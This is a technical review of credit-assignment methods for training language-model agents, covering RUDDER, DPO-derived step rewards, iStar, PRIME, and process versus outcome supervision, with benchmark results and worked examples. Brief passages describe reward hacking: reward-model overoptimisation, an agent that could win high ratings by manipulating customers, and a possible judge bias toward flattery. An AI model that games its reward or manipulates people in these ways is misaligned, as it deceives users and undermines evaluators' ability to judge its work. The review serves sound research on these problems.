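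The Atari system also departs from the theory. Each step's reward is the plain change in the prediction, and the system mixes in the original reward to limit the effect of bad predictions. The worse the prediction at the end of a stretch of play, the more weight the original reward gets. Once the error reaches one fifth of the largest possible score, the system stops using the redistributed rewards. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the rewards add up to the score, so the first theorem doesn't apply.

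### Long episodes and few examples

Arjona-Medina and colleagues list three limitations. Training the LSTM takes extra time, which may not be justified when rewards aren't delayed. LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences. And redistribution can introduce spurious rewards, as it did in Hero. The Atari system cuts long games into chunks of 512 steps and, during training, passes errors back through at most 128 steps. A language-model agent's 64 turns would fit within these limits if the network treated each turn as one step, but a household chore with more than 8,000 simulator steps would exceed them.

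The LSTM also needs many episodes to learn from. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) tested it on a simple task in which an agent must fetch a key and then open a chest. Trained on 2, 5 or 10 episodes, the LSTM detected 46% of the important steps, where a step counted as detected if its reward was above the episode's average.

Their alternative, which detected 96%, uses a technique for comparing proteins. It lines up a few successful demonstrations, finds the events they share, and scores a new episode by how well its events so far match that pattern. Each step's reward is the change in this score, and the method keeps RUDDER's end correction. However, the demonstrations must follow roughly the same strategy, which is more plausible for fetching a key than for repairing a program.

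A language model can also serve as the predictor. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, cut a model's written reasoning into segments and measure, after each one, how probable the model now finds the correct answer and a reference solution. A segment's credit depends on how much it raises those probabilities. This avoids training a second network and generating extra text, but it requires a known answer and a worked solution. If a problem has several very different solutions, Ielanskyi and colleagues warn, the estimates could be nonsensical, because they depend on the probability of the reference solution. (A later section covers other progress rewards for reasoning.)

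*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) reports the most recent comparison with RUDDER, on a task based on an example in the original RUDDER paper. An agent sees the brand of a broken watch and decides whether to repair it. Fifty steps later, it learns what the watch earned after transport costs. RUDDER needed 3,327 episodes on average to make the right decision 95% of the time, while Selvakumar's method needed 1,532. Both reached that level in all 20 runs.

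Selvakumar's method uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state the agent's actions control. It then averages the episode scores for each action at those points and ignores everything else. The task suits this approach almost perfectly because the state has five components and only one decision matters. The result is good evidence that a learned predictor wastes episodes when simple counting can find the important step, but counting requires a small, fully observable state.

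For a language-model agent, Selvakumar replaces the test with a rule and a search through memory. The rule marks every turn in which a tool call changes something in the environment. The search then finds the marked turns whose output most resembles the end of the episode, and those turns get a larger share of the credit. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that an agent solves through tool calls, the resulting agent succeeded on 46% of tasks, compared with 35% for an agent trained with equal credit. But success on the easiest tasks fell from 58% to 50%, and neither agent solved any of the hardest. Each method had only one training run, so the difference could be due to chance, and the experiment didn't include RUDDER.

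The weights in this second method are always positive, so they change the size of a turn's credit but not its sign. If the agent does one thing right in a failed episode, the method still penalizes that turn, perhaps more than before, whereas RUDDER can reward it.

### Using human comparisons

The RUDDER experiments used scores from games and simulators. If people compared episodes instead, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their comparisons would score each whole episode, and RUDDER would then divide that score among the steps.

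Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, tested a version of this for text. They start from an ordinary reward model, trained on comparisons of complete responses, and have it score a response after every token. If x is the prompt and y_{≤t} is the response up to token t, the token's reward is

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

The rewards add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to it, so subtracting it doesn't change which response is best. The last prediction is the reward model's score, so the rewards need no correction to match it.

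Li and colleagues compared these rewards with the usual practice of giving the whole score at the last token. In question answering with the language model LLaMA-7B, the step rewards raised the average reward-model score from 1.5 to 3.5. GPT-4, acting as an independent judge, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model 59.5% of the time, up from 33.5% with the last-token reward. With the newer LLaMA3, the step rewards led GPT-4 to prefer the trained model more often (44.5% against 38%), but also to prefer the starting model more often (31.5% against 25.5%). In summarisation with LLaMA3, the reward-model score rose slightly, but GPT-4's preference for the trained model didn't. Better step rewards help a model raise its score, but the score may rise without another judge seeing any improvement.

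In another test, Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total unchanged. The model still did better than with a single reward at the end. This is consistent with the first theorem, which allows badly distributed rewards as long as they add up correctly.

RED's reward model learns only from complete responses, so unlike RUDDER's model, it isn't trained to predict the final score from an unfinished one. This omission would matter more for agents. Suppose a reward model is trained on human comparisons of complete shopping episodes, then scores an episode that stops with the right product open but nothing bought. The model may well score it near 0, because a complete episode that ended there would be a failure. The score would jump only at the purchase, which would get all the credit. Li and colleagues say that their method can't accurately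 reward individual steps of reasoning.

The obvious fix is to train a second network to predict, from each unfinished episode, the score that the reward model will give the finished one. RUDDER's theorems would apply without changes, but nobody appears to have tested this on long agent episodes with human comparisons, so its benefits are an inference. Hindsight PRIOR, a robotics method, does redistribute a score trained on preferences, but in a different way. The reward model can score every new episode, so the end correction could always be computed. This would correct the second network's mistakes but not the reward model's. For example, if the reward model overrates warranties, the step rewards will still add up to exactly the score it gives, and the agent will still buy them.

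## Step rewards from the policy's own probabilities

Most of the methods so far first fit a reward or a score to people's judgments and then train a policy on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced in 2023 for language models, skips the first stage. It adjusts the policy directly until its probabilities account for the comparisons. The trained policy still contains a reward for each step, which depends on how much training raised or lowered that step's probability.

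### From episode scores to step rewards

DPO assumes that a policy should earn a high score without straying far from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this training. A number β sets the price of straying. The policy that strikes the best balance gives an episode τ the probability

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z(s_0)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{S(\tau)/\beta}$$

where the normalising term Z(s₀) makes the probabilities of all episodes from the starting state s₀ add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

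$$S(\tau) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} + \beta\log Z(s_0)$$

Nobody knows Z(s₀), but it is the same for two episodes with the same start, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. If the agent's actions fully determine what happens next, an episode's probability is the product of its step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

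$$S(A) - S(B) = \sum_{t \in A}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} - \sum_{t \in B}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss on people's choices. Each term of the sum can then serve as a step reward.

For the shopping agent, let β be 1, and let the reference policy open the right product half the time and always do the same thing at the other steps. A score difference of 2 then gives these rewards:

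| | Search | Open a product | Pick a size | Buy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training, both episodes | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | |
| Probability after training, episode A | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | |
| Step reward, episode A | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Probability after training, episode B | 1 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | |
| Step reward, episode B | 0 | −1.43 | 0 | 0 | −1.43 |

The sums differ by 2, and the whole difference falls on the choice of product.

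### When the terms are advantages

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what each term means. For the best policy,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where V* is the value of a state after subtracting the price of straying. This is potential shaping with V* as the potential, and the result is an optimal advantage for the penalised task. In the example, the results page is worth 1.43 and the right product's page 2, which gives the 0.57 in the table. As β shrinks, the two rewards for opening a product approach the ordinary optimal advantages, 0 and −2.

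Reading log-ratios as step rewards requires that both episodes start in the same state and run to the end, that the environment is predictable, and that people judge by the sum of the rewards. Under those conditions, Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent the preferences produced by any step rewards. Because rewards that differ only by shaping lead to the same best policy, the log-ratios also determine the potential, which comparisons leave open.

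With few comparisons, however, many policies can fit them. Suppose the reference policy picks the requested size only half the time. A trained policy could still open either product equally often, but pick the requested size 88% of the time on the right product's page and 12% of the time on the wrong product's page. It would fit the comparison of A and B just as well, and the step that picks a size would get the whole difference in reward.

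*From r to Q* offers one worked example, and a few more in an appendix, as evidence that DPO finds the right step. In the first, the researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The token rewards of a DPO-trained model picked out the false words and barely changed elsewhere. This is encouraging, but a reader can spot those errors without knowing any later outcome.

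### When the normalising term does not cancel

In the derivation above, the values of intermediate states cancel one after another, so the two episodes may differ in length. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from the formula for a single decision. Applying that formula at every turn leaves a separate normalising term for each state, and these terms don't cancel. The paper's method, DMPO, therefore penalises the agent for changing how often it visits each state and takes each action there. With this penalty, the unknown constant, β log Z, is the same at every step.

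The constant still does not cancel when the episodes differ in length. Without discounting, a preferred episode of 10 steps and a rejected one of 30 leave 20 extra copies in the difference between their sums. DMPO divides each episode's sum by its length, adjusted for discounting, so that each side has one copy and the two cancel. This makes a step in a long episode count for less than a step in a short one. *SDPO* (2025) points out that the DMPO derivation applies the discount factor twice, and instead controls length directly by comparing segments cut from the two episodes.

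In tests on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, agents based on Llama 2 earned an average reward of 0.666 with DMPO and 0.641 with DPO. DMPO did worse than DPO on familiar tasks in a simulated household. Its advantage was clearer when the rejected episodes were full of repeated actions or meaningless words. DPO's performance fell quickly as those episodes got longer, while DMPO's held up.

Chance in the environment is harder to remove. Suppose an agent makes identical choices in two shopping episodes, but the shoes are in stock in only one. People prefer that episode, but the log-ratios can't account for the preference because they are equal for both episodes. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) isolates the missing term, which comes from the environment's randomness and is usually infeasible to compute. The term is zero only if the same history always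 leads to the same observation.

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy's log-probabilities can still yield the best policy in environments with random outcomes if judges compare two actions in the same state. The judges must then know each action's long-term value, averaged over those outcomes, which whole-episode comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary.

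### Implicit process reward models and PRIME

A process reward model scores each step instead of only the result, and training one usually requires labels for steps. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train one from labels for whole solutions. They define a solution's score as its log-ratio and train the model so that this score predicts whether the final answer is correct, using either DPO on pairs or a cross-entropy loss on single solutions. Each step's reward is then its own log-ratio. They call the result an implicit process reward model.

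Their main theorem concerns an unfinished solution. The sum of the log-ratios so far equals

$$q_t = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{S/\beta}\right]$$

where the average covers all the ways in which the reference model might continue, and S is the score that the trained model gives each finished solution. This makes q_t a kind of expected score. But the identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the partial sums agree with the model's own final scores, and those may be wrong for continuations that never appeared in training.

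The method did well at choosing the best of several solutions to maths problems. Using less than 1/38 of the training data, it beat a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling many continuations. Adding step labels brought no further improvement. However, the test measures how well a model chooses among complete solutions, which it can do without locating errors.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) presents PRIME, which applies the idea to reinforcement learning. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and the implicit reward model trains on the results before the next round. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME then combines the token rewards with the outcome reward and compares them with those of the other solutions to the same problem.

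PRIME improved a 7-billion-parameter maths model by an average of 15.1%, and the trained model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth of the training data. The model card, Hugging Face's *Eurus 2 7B PRIME*, lists no separate data for a reward model, but lists 618,000 examples for the Qwen model's reward model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the step rewards, since training on outcomes alone would also have improved the starting model.

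### iStar's training loop

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, extend this line to agents that act over many turns. Their method, iStar, comes from Tongyi Lab, part of Alibaba, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It treats a whole turn, with its reasoning and its action, as one step. Two language models train side by side, the policy and an implicit reward model that normally starts as a copy of it. Each round has five parts:

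1. The policy attempts each task eight times.
2. A program or a judge model scores every episode. The software pairs successful episodes with unsuccessful ones from the same task.
3. The reward model gives each step the reward β log(π_φ/π_old), where π_φ is the reward model's probability for the step and π_old is the probability under the policy that has just acted. β is 0.05.
4. The reward model trains on the pairs with the DPO loss. The loss counts only the text that the agent wrote, not the environment's replies.
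5. The policy trains on a combination of episode and step signals, and the updated policy becomes the new reference.

To combine the signals, iStar first compares each episode's score with the other attempts at the task, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It does the same with the rewards of all the steps in the eight attempts. The advantage of step t in episode i is then

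$$A(a^i_t) = A^E(\tau_i) + \alpha\,A^S(a^i_t)$$

where A^E is the episode part, A^S the step part, and α is 1. If a failed episode has an episode part of −1 and one of its steps has a step part of +1.5, training makes that step more likely. Subtracting the mean also removes any constant error in the step rewards, such as the one that made the agent in an earlier section loop or give up. And since each step gets credit only for its own reward, starting a loop earns nothing from the steps that follow. A step with a mistakenly high reward still becomes more likely.

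### Results with and without a checkable answer

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo some mistakes. A program checks success in both. Each percentage below is the average of the best validation scores from three runs. RLOO and GRPO are standard algorithms that compare attempts at the same task using only their outcomes.

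| Method | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| RLOO | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| GRPO | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | not tested |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

On both tasks, iStar's gain over plain RLOO is much larger than the spread between runs. On WebShop, iStar also reached RLOO's score in about half as many training steps.

The third benchmark, SOTOPIA, has no checkable answers. Two agents with private goals hold a conversation, such as a negotiation, and GPT-4o rates how well each reached its goal on a scale of 0 to 10. In training, episodes rated above 6 count as preferred. On the hard scenarios, a Llama model trained with iStar averaged 8.06 when it talked to itself, compared with 7.92 for GRPO, and 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o, compared with 6.68. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points,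 or about 2% and 7%. The smaller gain is no larger than the spread between runs. The larger one is more convincing, although GPT-4o was both the judge and the other speaker.

SOTOPIA is the closest of the three to learning from human comparisons, but no people took part. They could hardly have done so for about 102,000 conversations (128 in each of 800 rounds). The derivation also fits SOTOPIA least well, because the other speaker's replies can vary by chance, and the agent's previous message may get credit for a reply that was generous by chance.

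Training the policy itself with DPO on SOTOPIA scored much lower, at 6.40 with a fixed set of episodes and 6.68 with new ones. So most of the improvement over DPO came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the outcome, and the step rewards added a little.

The ablations, each from a single run, suggest that the way of using the step rewards matters a lot:

| Version | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
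|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (RLOO) | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| The puzzle's own step rewards | – | 87.5 |
| Step rewards added to the outcome before computing advantages | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| A reward for each token instead of each turn | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Full iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

WebShop success was 79.7% when α, the weight on the step rewards, was 0.5, 89.1% when it was 1, and 78.1% when it was 2. Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 thus removed nearly all of the step rewards' benefit. Adding a penalty for diverging from the original model reduced success to 82.8%. The full version's 89.1% is above its three-run average of 86.5%, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

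### Rewards learned from the same episodes

iStar's reward model is trained only on rankings of the policy's own episodes. Each update pushes all the steps of an episode equally, as with the clips in the 2017 experiments, so any difference between the steps' rewards must come from what the episodes share and from how the network generalises. It may generalise well, since a language model has been trained on many examples of sensible shopping, but the loss does not check the individual steps.

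Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested this with ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the wrong step in mathematical reasoning. With a small Qwen model, step rewards from DPO scored 27.8 out of 100 and those from an implicit process reward model scored 25.4, while a model with a different training loss scored 39.1. The three were much closer at choosing the best complete solution, with 26.3%, 25.1% and 28.1% correct. With a larger Qwen model, they were nearly equal at choosing solutions, but DPO was still about 3 points worse at finding errors. Some of the failure may be because the models had trained on solutions formatted differently from those in the benchmark.

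The better model keeps the log-ratio but trains it after every token. The running sum, divided by the number of tokens so far, has to predict whether the solution will succeed. This is close to RUDDER's way of predicting the final score throughout an episode. Gao and colleagues then used the different rewards to train policies, and measured average accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

| Starting model | Outcome only (GRPO) | GRPO with DPO step rewards | PRIME | GRPO with running predictions |
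|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 14.5 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 33.5 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

DPO step rewards helped two models and harmed two. PRIME helped both Qwen models and harmed both Llama models, leaving the larger Llama slightly below its accuracy of 9.3 before reinforcement learning. Many of these differences are small, but they don't support the idea that an implicit step reward reliably helps.

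An agent that optimises such a reward may also find episodes that the comparisons never covered. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used a toy task small enough to list every possible episode, and found that DPO and two similar methods tend to put a significant share of the probability on episodes outside the training data. The log-ratio gives a positive reward wherever training has raised a probability, whether or not the reward is deserved. Rafailov and colleagues saw a related failure when they searched for the most probable summaries under a DPO-trained model. When they kept five candidates at each step, GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries 10–15% more often, but keeping more candidates lowered that rate again and made the summaries extremely long.

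Updating the reward model alongside the policy is meant to prevent this, for the same reason that people had to keep answering as the Pong agent improved. On WebShop, iStar improved steadily, while PRIME, which also updates its reward model, stalled and fluctuated. Liu and colleagues blame PRIME's token-level rewards. Regular updates evidently don't guarantee stability. None of the iStar ablations freezes the reward model or trains it on separate episodes, so it is unknown how much the updates help.

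In iStar's published algorithm, the reward model scores each batch of episodes before training on it, so the scores don't just repeat the verdicts on those episodes. The paper's overview describes the opposite order. In either case, the verdicts come from the same judge that supplies the episode signal, so updating the reward model can't correct the judge's errors, such as a possible bias toward flattery in negotiations.

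## Judging each step directly

iStar and PRIME derive their step rewards from judgments of whole episodes, so nobody has judged any single step. In process supervision, a person, a program or a language model evaluates each step. A process reward model usually learns to predict these judgments so that it can score new steps with less effort. The alternative, outcome supervision, trains on final results alone. A step's score can mean that the step contains no mistake, that the agent will probably succeed from there, or that the step improved the agent's chances. The same step often scores differently under these three meanings.

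### People who mark mistakes

For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators read a model's solution to a grade-school maths problem alongside a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that contained false information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before it was labelled "correct", and that step and every later one were labelled "incorrect". A step's label therefore shows whether the solution is still correct at that point, so even a flawless calculation is labelled "incorrect" if it follows a major mistake. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because some annotators agreed too little with others and some problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

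In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected a far larger dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style maths problems. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. They marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and they faced further hidden test questions during the work.

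Because these labels are expensive, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. Each of these contains at least one mistake that the model failed to detect. In a simulation where a large reward model supplied the labels, a similar selection method made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. In an earlier phase, they had chosen between alternative steps and continued the solution, and they often got stuck in long runs of reasonable-sounding neutral steps that made no progress.

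The best way of scoring solutions was to count neutral steps as positive and multiply the probabilities that the individual steps are acceptable. This discards the distinction between positive and neutral steps, which could have captured progress as well as correctness. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that labels of this kind indicate whether a step is correct, but not necessarily whether it leads toward a solution.

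### Estimating success from sampled continuations

A program can label steps without human help if it can check final answers. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A language model (the "completer") continues the solution from that step eight times, and the program checks each final answer. The "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

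The same procedure works for the shopping agent. Suppose 6 of 8 continuations from the results page end with the customer getting the right product. In the episode to be labelled, the agent then opens the wrong product. From that page, it goes back and gets the right one in only 2 of 8 continuations. The estimated success rate falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the progress of the step is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

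If the success rate was also 0.75 before the search and picking a size doesn't change it, the whole of episode B looks like this:

| | Search | Open the wrong product | Pick the requested size | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct so far | yes | no | no | no |
| Hard label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate after the step (soft label) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Progress | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

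Only the last row penalizes the mistake without also penalizing the choice of the right size that followed. It also penalizes the purchase separately, because buying ended the agent's chance to go back. The progress values add up to −0.75, which is the final result (0) minus the initial success rate (0.75). They are RUDDER's rewards, but computed by sampling instead of from a learned prediction.

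The hard label misses the mistake. With a true success rate of 0.25, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 90% of the time. When Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own marks on 160 steps, the labels were 86% accurate with four continuations, but adding more made them less accurate by producing false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human marks as the number of continuations grew. But reward models trained on either kind of label performed about equally well.

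Soft labels are noisy in a different way. The standard error of the −0.5 above is about 0.22, so the true change could easily be −0.2 or −0.8. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 150 continuations at each point. Computation is cheaper than human labelling, but a large dataset needs a lot of it. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions, which at six steps each would mean some 21 million continuations. OmegaPRM, a method covered in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reduces the computation by using binary search to find the first error. In a 64-step solution, it tests about six positions instead of 64.

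The estimates also depend on the model that continues from each step, called the completer. A weak completer can fail even after a good step. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers, and ones trained on the same questions, produced better labels. Agents also have to return to the same state eight times. This is possible in a simulated shop, but a robot that has broken a glass can't restore it and try again.

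### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose rewarding each step of a mathematical solution for progress rather than correctness. They measure progress as the change in the probability of eventually reaching the correct answer. They argue that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the answer, so rewarding only correct steps could stop it from exploring.

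They also argue against using the success rate itself, using the example of a search that keeps only the most promising partial solutions. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking by success rate keeps the first step and drops the second, because the rate depends on the position before the step as well as on the step itself.

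Success rates can mislead training too. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that an agent that maximises the sum of success rates can end up with a worse policy, while the advantages of any policy are safe to use as step rewards. Suppose the shopping agent first picks one of two shops, then a product. In the first shop, 90% of purchases succeed whatever the agent picks. In the second, the right product always succeeds and the wrong one always fails. The success rates come from an agent that makes both choices at random, so the rate before the first choice is 0.7.

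| | Reward for picking the shop | Reward for the best product choice | Sum | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shop, paid by success rate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Second shop, paid by success rate | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| First shop, paid by progress | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second shop, paid by progress | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

Success rates favour the first shop because they pay for the same prospects twice. Progress adds up to the final success rate minus 0.7, so it always ranks policies correctly, even though the random agent that supplied the estimates is terrible at shopping. (The guarantee for estimated advantages has an error term that grows with the length of the episode and the error of the estimates.)

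There is a catch. If the continuations come from the policy in training, its progress rewards add nothing new on average, because a standard algorithm already estimates advantages from the outcomes. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate "prover" policy μ, and train the policy π with the effective reward

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where Q^π is the policy's own success rate after the step, A^μ is the prover's progress, and α sets the weight of the second term.

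A prover's success rate doesn't separate good steps from useless ones if the prover is so strong that it succeeds from almost anywhere, or so weak that it fails from everywhere. A convenient choice of prover makes K attempts with the policy and keeps the best. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, as long as it can recognise a correct answer. On a hard problem, a good step might raise p from 0.02 to 0.05, a change that eight samples would almost never reveal. With K = 16, the same step raises the prover's success rate from 0.28 to 0.56. On an easy problem, a drop in p from 0.75 to 0.25 barely changes the success rate at K = 16, because the prover still succeeds 99% of the time after the drop. The right prover therefore depends on the policy and the problem. Setlur and colleagues found that even provers weaker than the policy could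 improve the policy.

"Rewarding Progress" tested this method on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Compared with a reward model that judges only final results, progress rewards made reinforcement learning 5 to 6 times as sample-efficient and raised the trained models' accuracy by more than 6%. The paper reports that earlier step-level reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning. The method still needs answers that a program can check.

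### Language models with a rubric

When no program can check the result, a language model can judge each step against written criteria. The score records the model's judgment of whether the step meets the criteria. Whether the score also predicts success depends on who wrote the criteria.

*PRO-Step* (2026) uses this approach for models that search for documents before they answer a question. The language model QwQ-32B labelled each step according to a six-part rubric, and a process reward model learned from the labels. When the research team marked 50 episodes by the same criteria, they agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. Claude Opus 4.7 also relabelled 500 samples and agreed with QwQ-32B most on the correctness of answers and the quality of searches. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of this second check, so it provides less evidence about them. The system adds the process model's score,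 with a weight of 0.3, to a value based on how well the final answer matches the correct one.

*ScalePRM* (2025) uses a language model to mark each step of a solution correct or incorrect without reference answers. It uses more compute for verification to improve the labels. Repeated checks can average out the model's random errors, but not errors it makes every time.

A language-model judge needs much more compute for a long episode than for a short solution. The software-repair agent from the first section takes about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. A judge that rereads the history at every turn would have to process more than 4 million tokens for one such episode, unless it can store and reuse earlier computations. Judges that write a critique before scoring tend to be more accurate than models that output only a number, according to the survey by Liu and Xu's group, but they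 are also slower.

### Process against outcome supervision

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison, in 2022. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often at least one step was wrong. In these results, the model either picks its most common answer from 96 attempts or lets a reward model select one:

| Training and selection | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
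|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions, most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with the step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

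Step labels made little difference to the final answers. They improved the reasoning, but a reward model trained only on outcomes improved it nearly as much. Surprisingly, this was because that model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a sound step was apparently easier for the network than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. An agent that deals with customers, for example, might well get high ratings by manipulating them.

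Six months later, Lightman and colleagues reported that process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision. Their model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and maths exams, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The two models had trained on different data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison using identical solutions, labelled by the large process model instead of people. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. The researchers attribute the earlier tie to the small number of step labels used in 2022.

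All these tests measured how well a reward model selects among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the model that wrote the solutions. Wang and colleagues did, and found a smaller advantage for step rewards. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the language model Mistral-7B on a set of competition problems from 28.6% to 31.3% with outcome rewards and to 33.0% with step rewards. Afterwards, using the step reward model to select among the improved model's solutions gave 41.1% accuracy, compared with 42.3% for taking the most common answer.

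Later work has found the same split. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better for selection and search when reliable step labels exist, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and outcome rewards sometimes win. They suspect the cause is noisy step labels, which also make the models easier to exploit, as the next section explains. Training is more sensitive to the judge's mistakes than selection is, because it keeps changing the policy towards whatever scores well, while selection only chooses among existing solutions. The uneven results of PRIME and DPO step rewards in the previous section are consistent with this.

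### Why outcomes might be enough in theory

Jia and colleagues question whether step labels provide any fundamental advantage in the first place. They start from the regression that fits step rewards to episode scores, and ask how far off the resulting estimate of a policy's score can be. If the data contain N episodes of H steps, and scores lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most of the order of

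$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which the policy takes any single step more often than the data do. Learning from true step rewards also requires this sort of coverage, so outcome labels are harder by at most a power of H.

The proof is difficult because errors in step rewards can cancel. A model might overrate an early step by 0.3, underrate a later one by 0.3, and still predict every score correctly. But suppose many episodes pass through the same state, and what happens afterwards depends only on that state. Then any route to the state can be followed by any continuation. The errors can cancel in all these combinations only if every route has nearly the same error and every continuation has the opposite one. So a new policy that mixes the routes and continuations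 differently will still get an accurate score.

The same argument works for Bradley–Terry comparisons, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible score. It assumes that the data are fixed in advance, that all episodes are drawn independently from one policy, that an episode's score is the sum of its step rewards, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. The data must also cover every policy that training might produce, although a cautious version of the method only needs them to cover the best policy.

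The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. Their state is usually the whole text so far, so different routes never lead to the same state, and covering the last step means covering the entire episode. In the earlier 20-step example of poor coverage, this makes C about a million. Jia and colleagues make the same point about token-level training, and expect their bounds to be more useful in settings such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same state.

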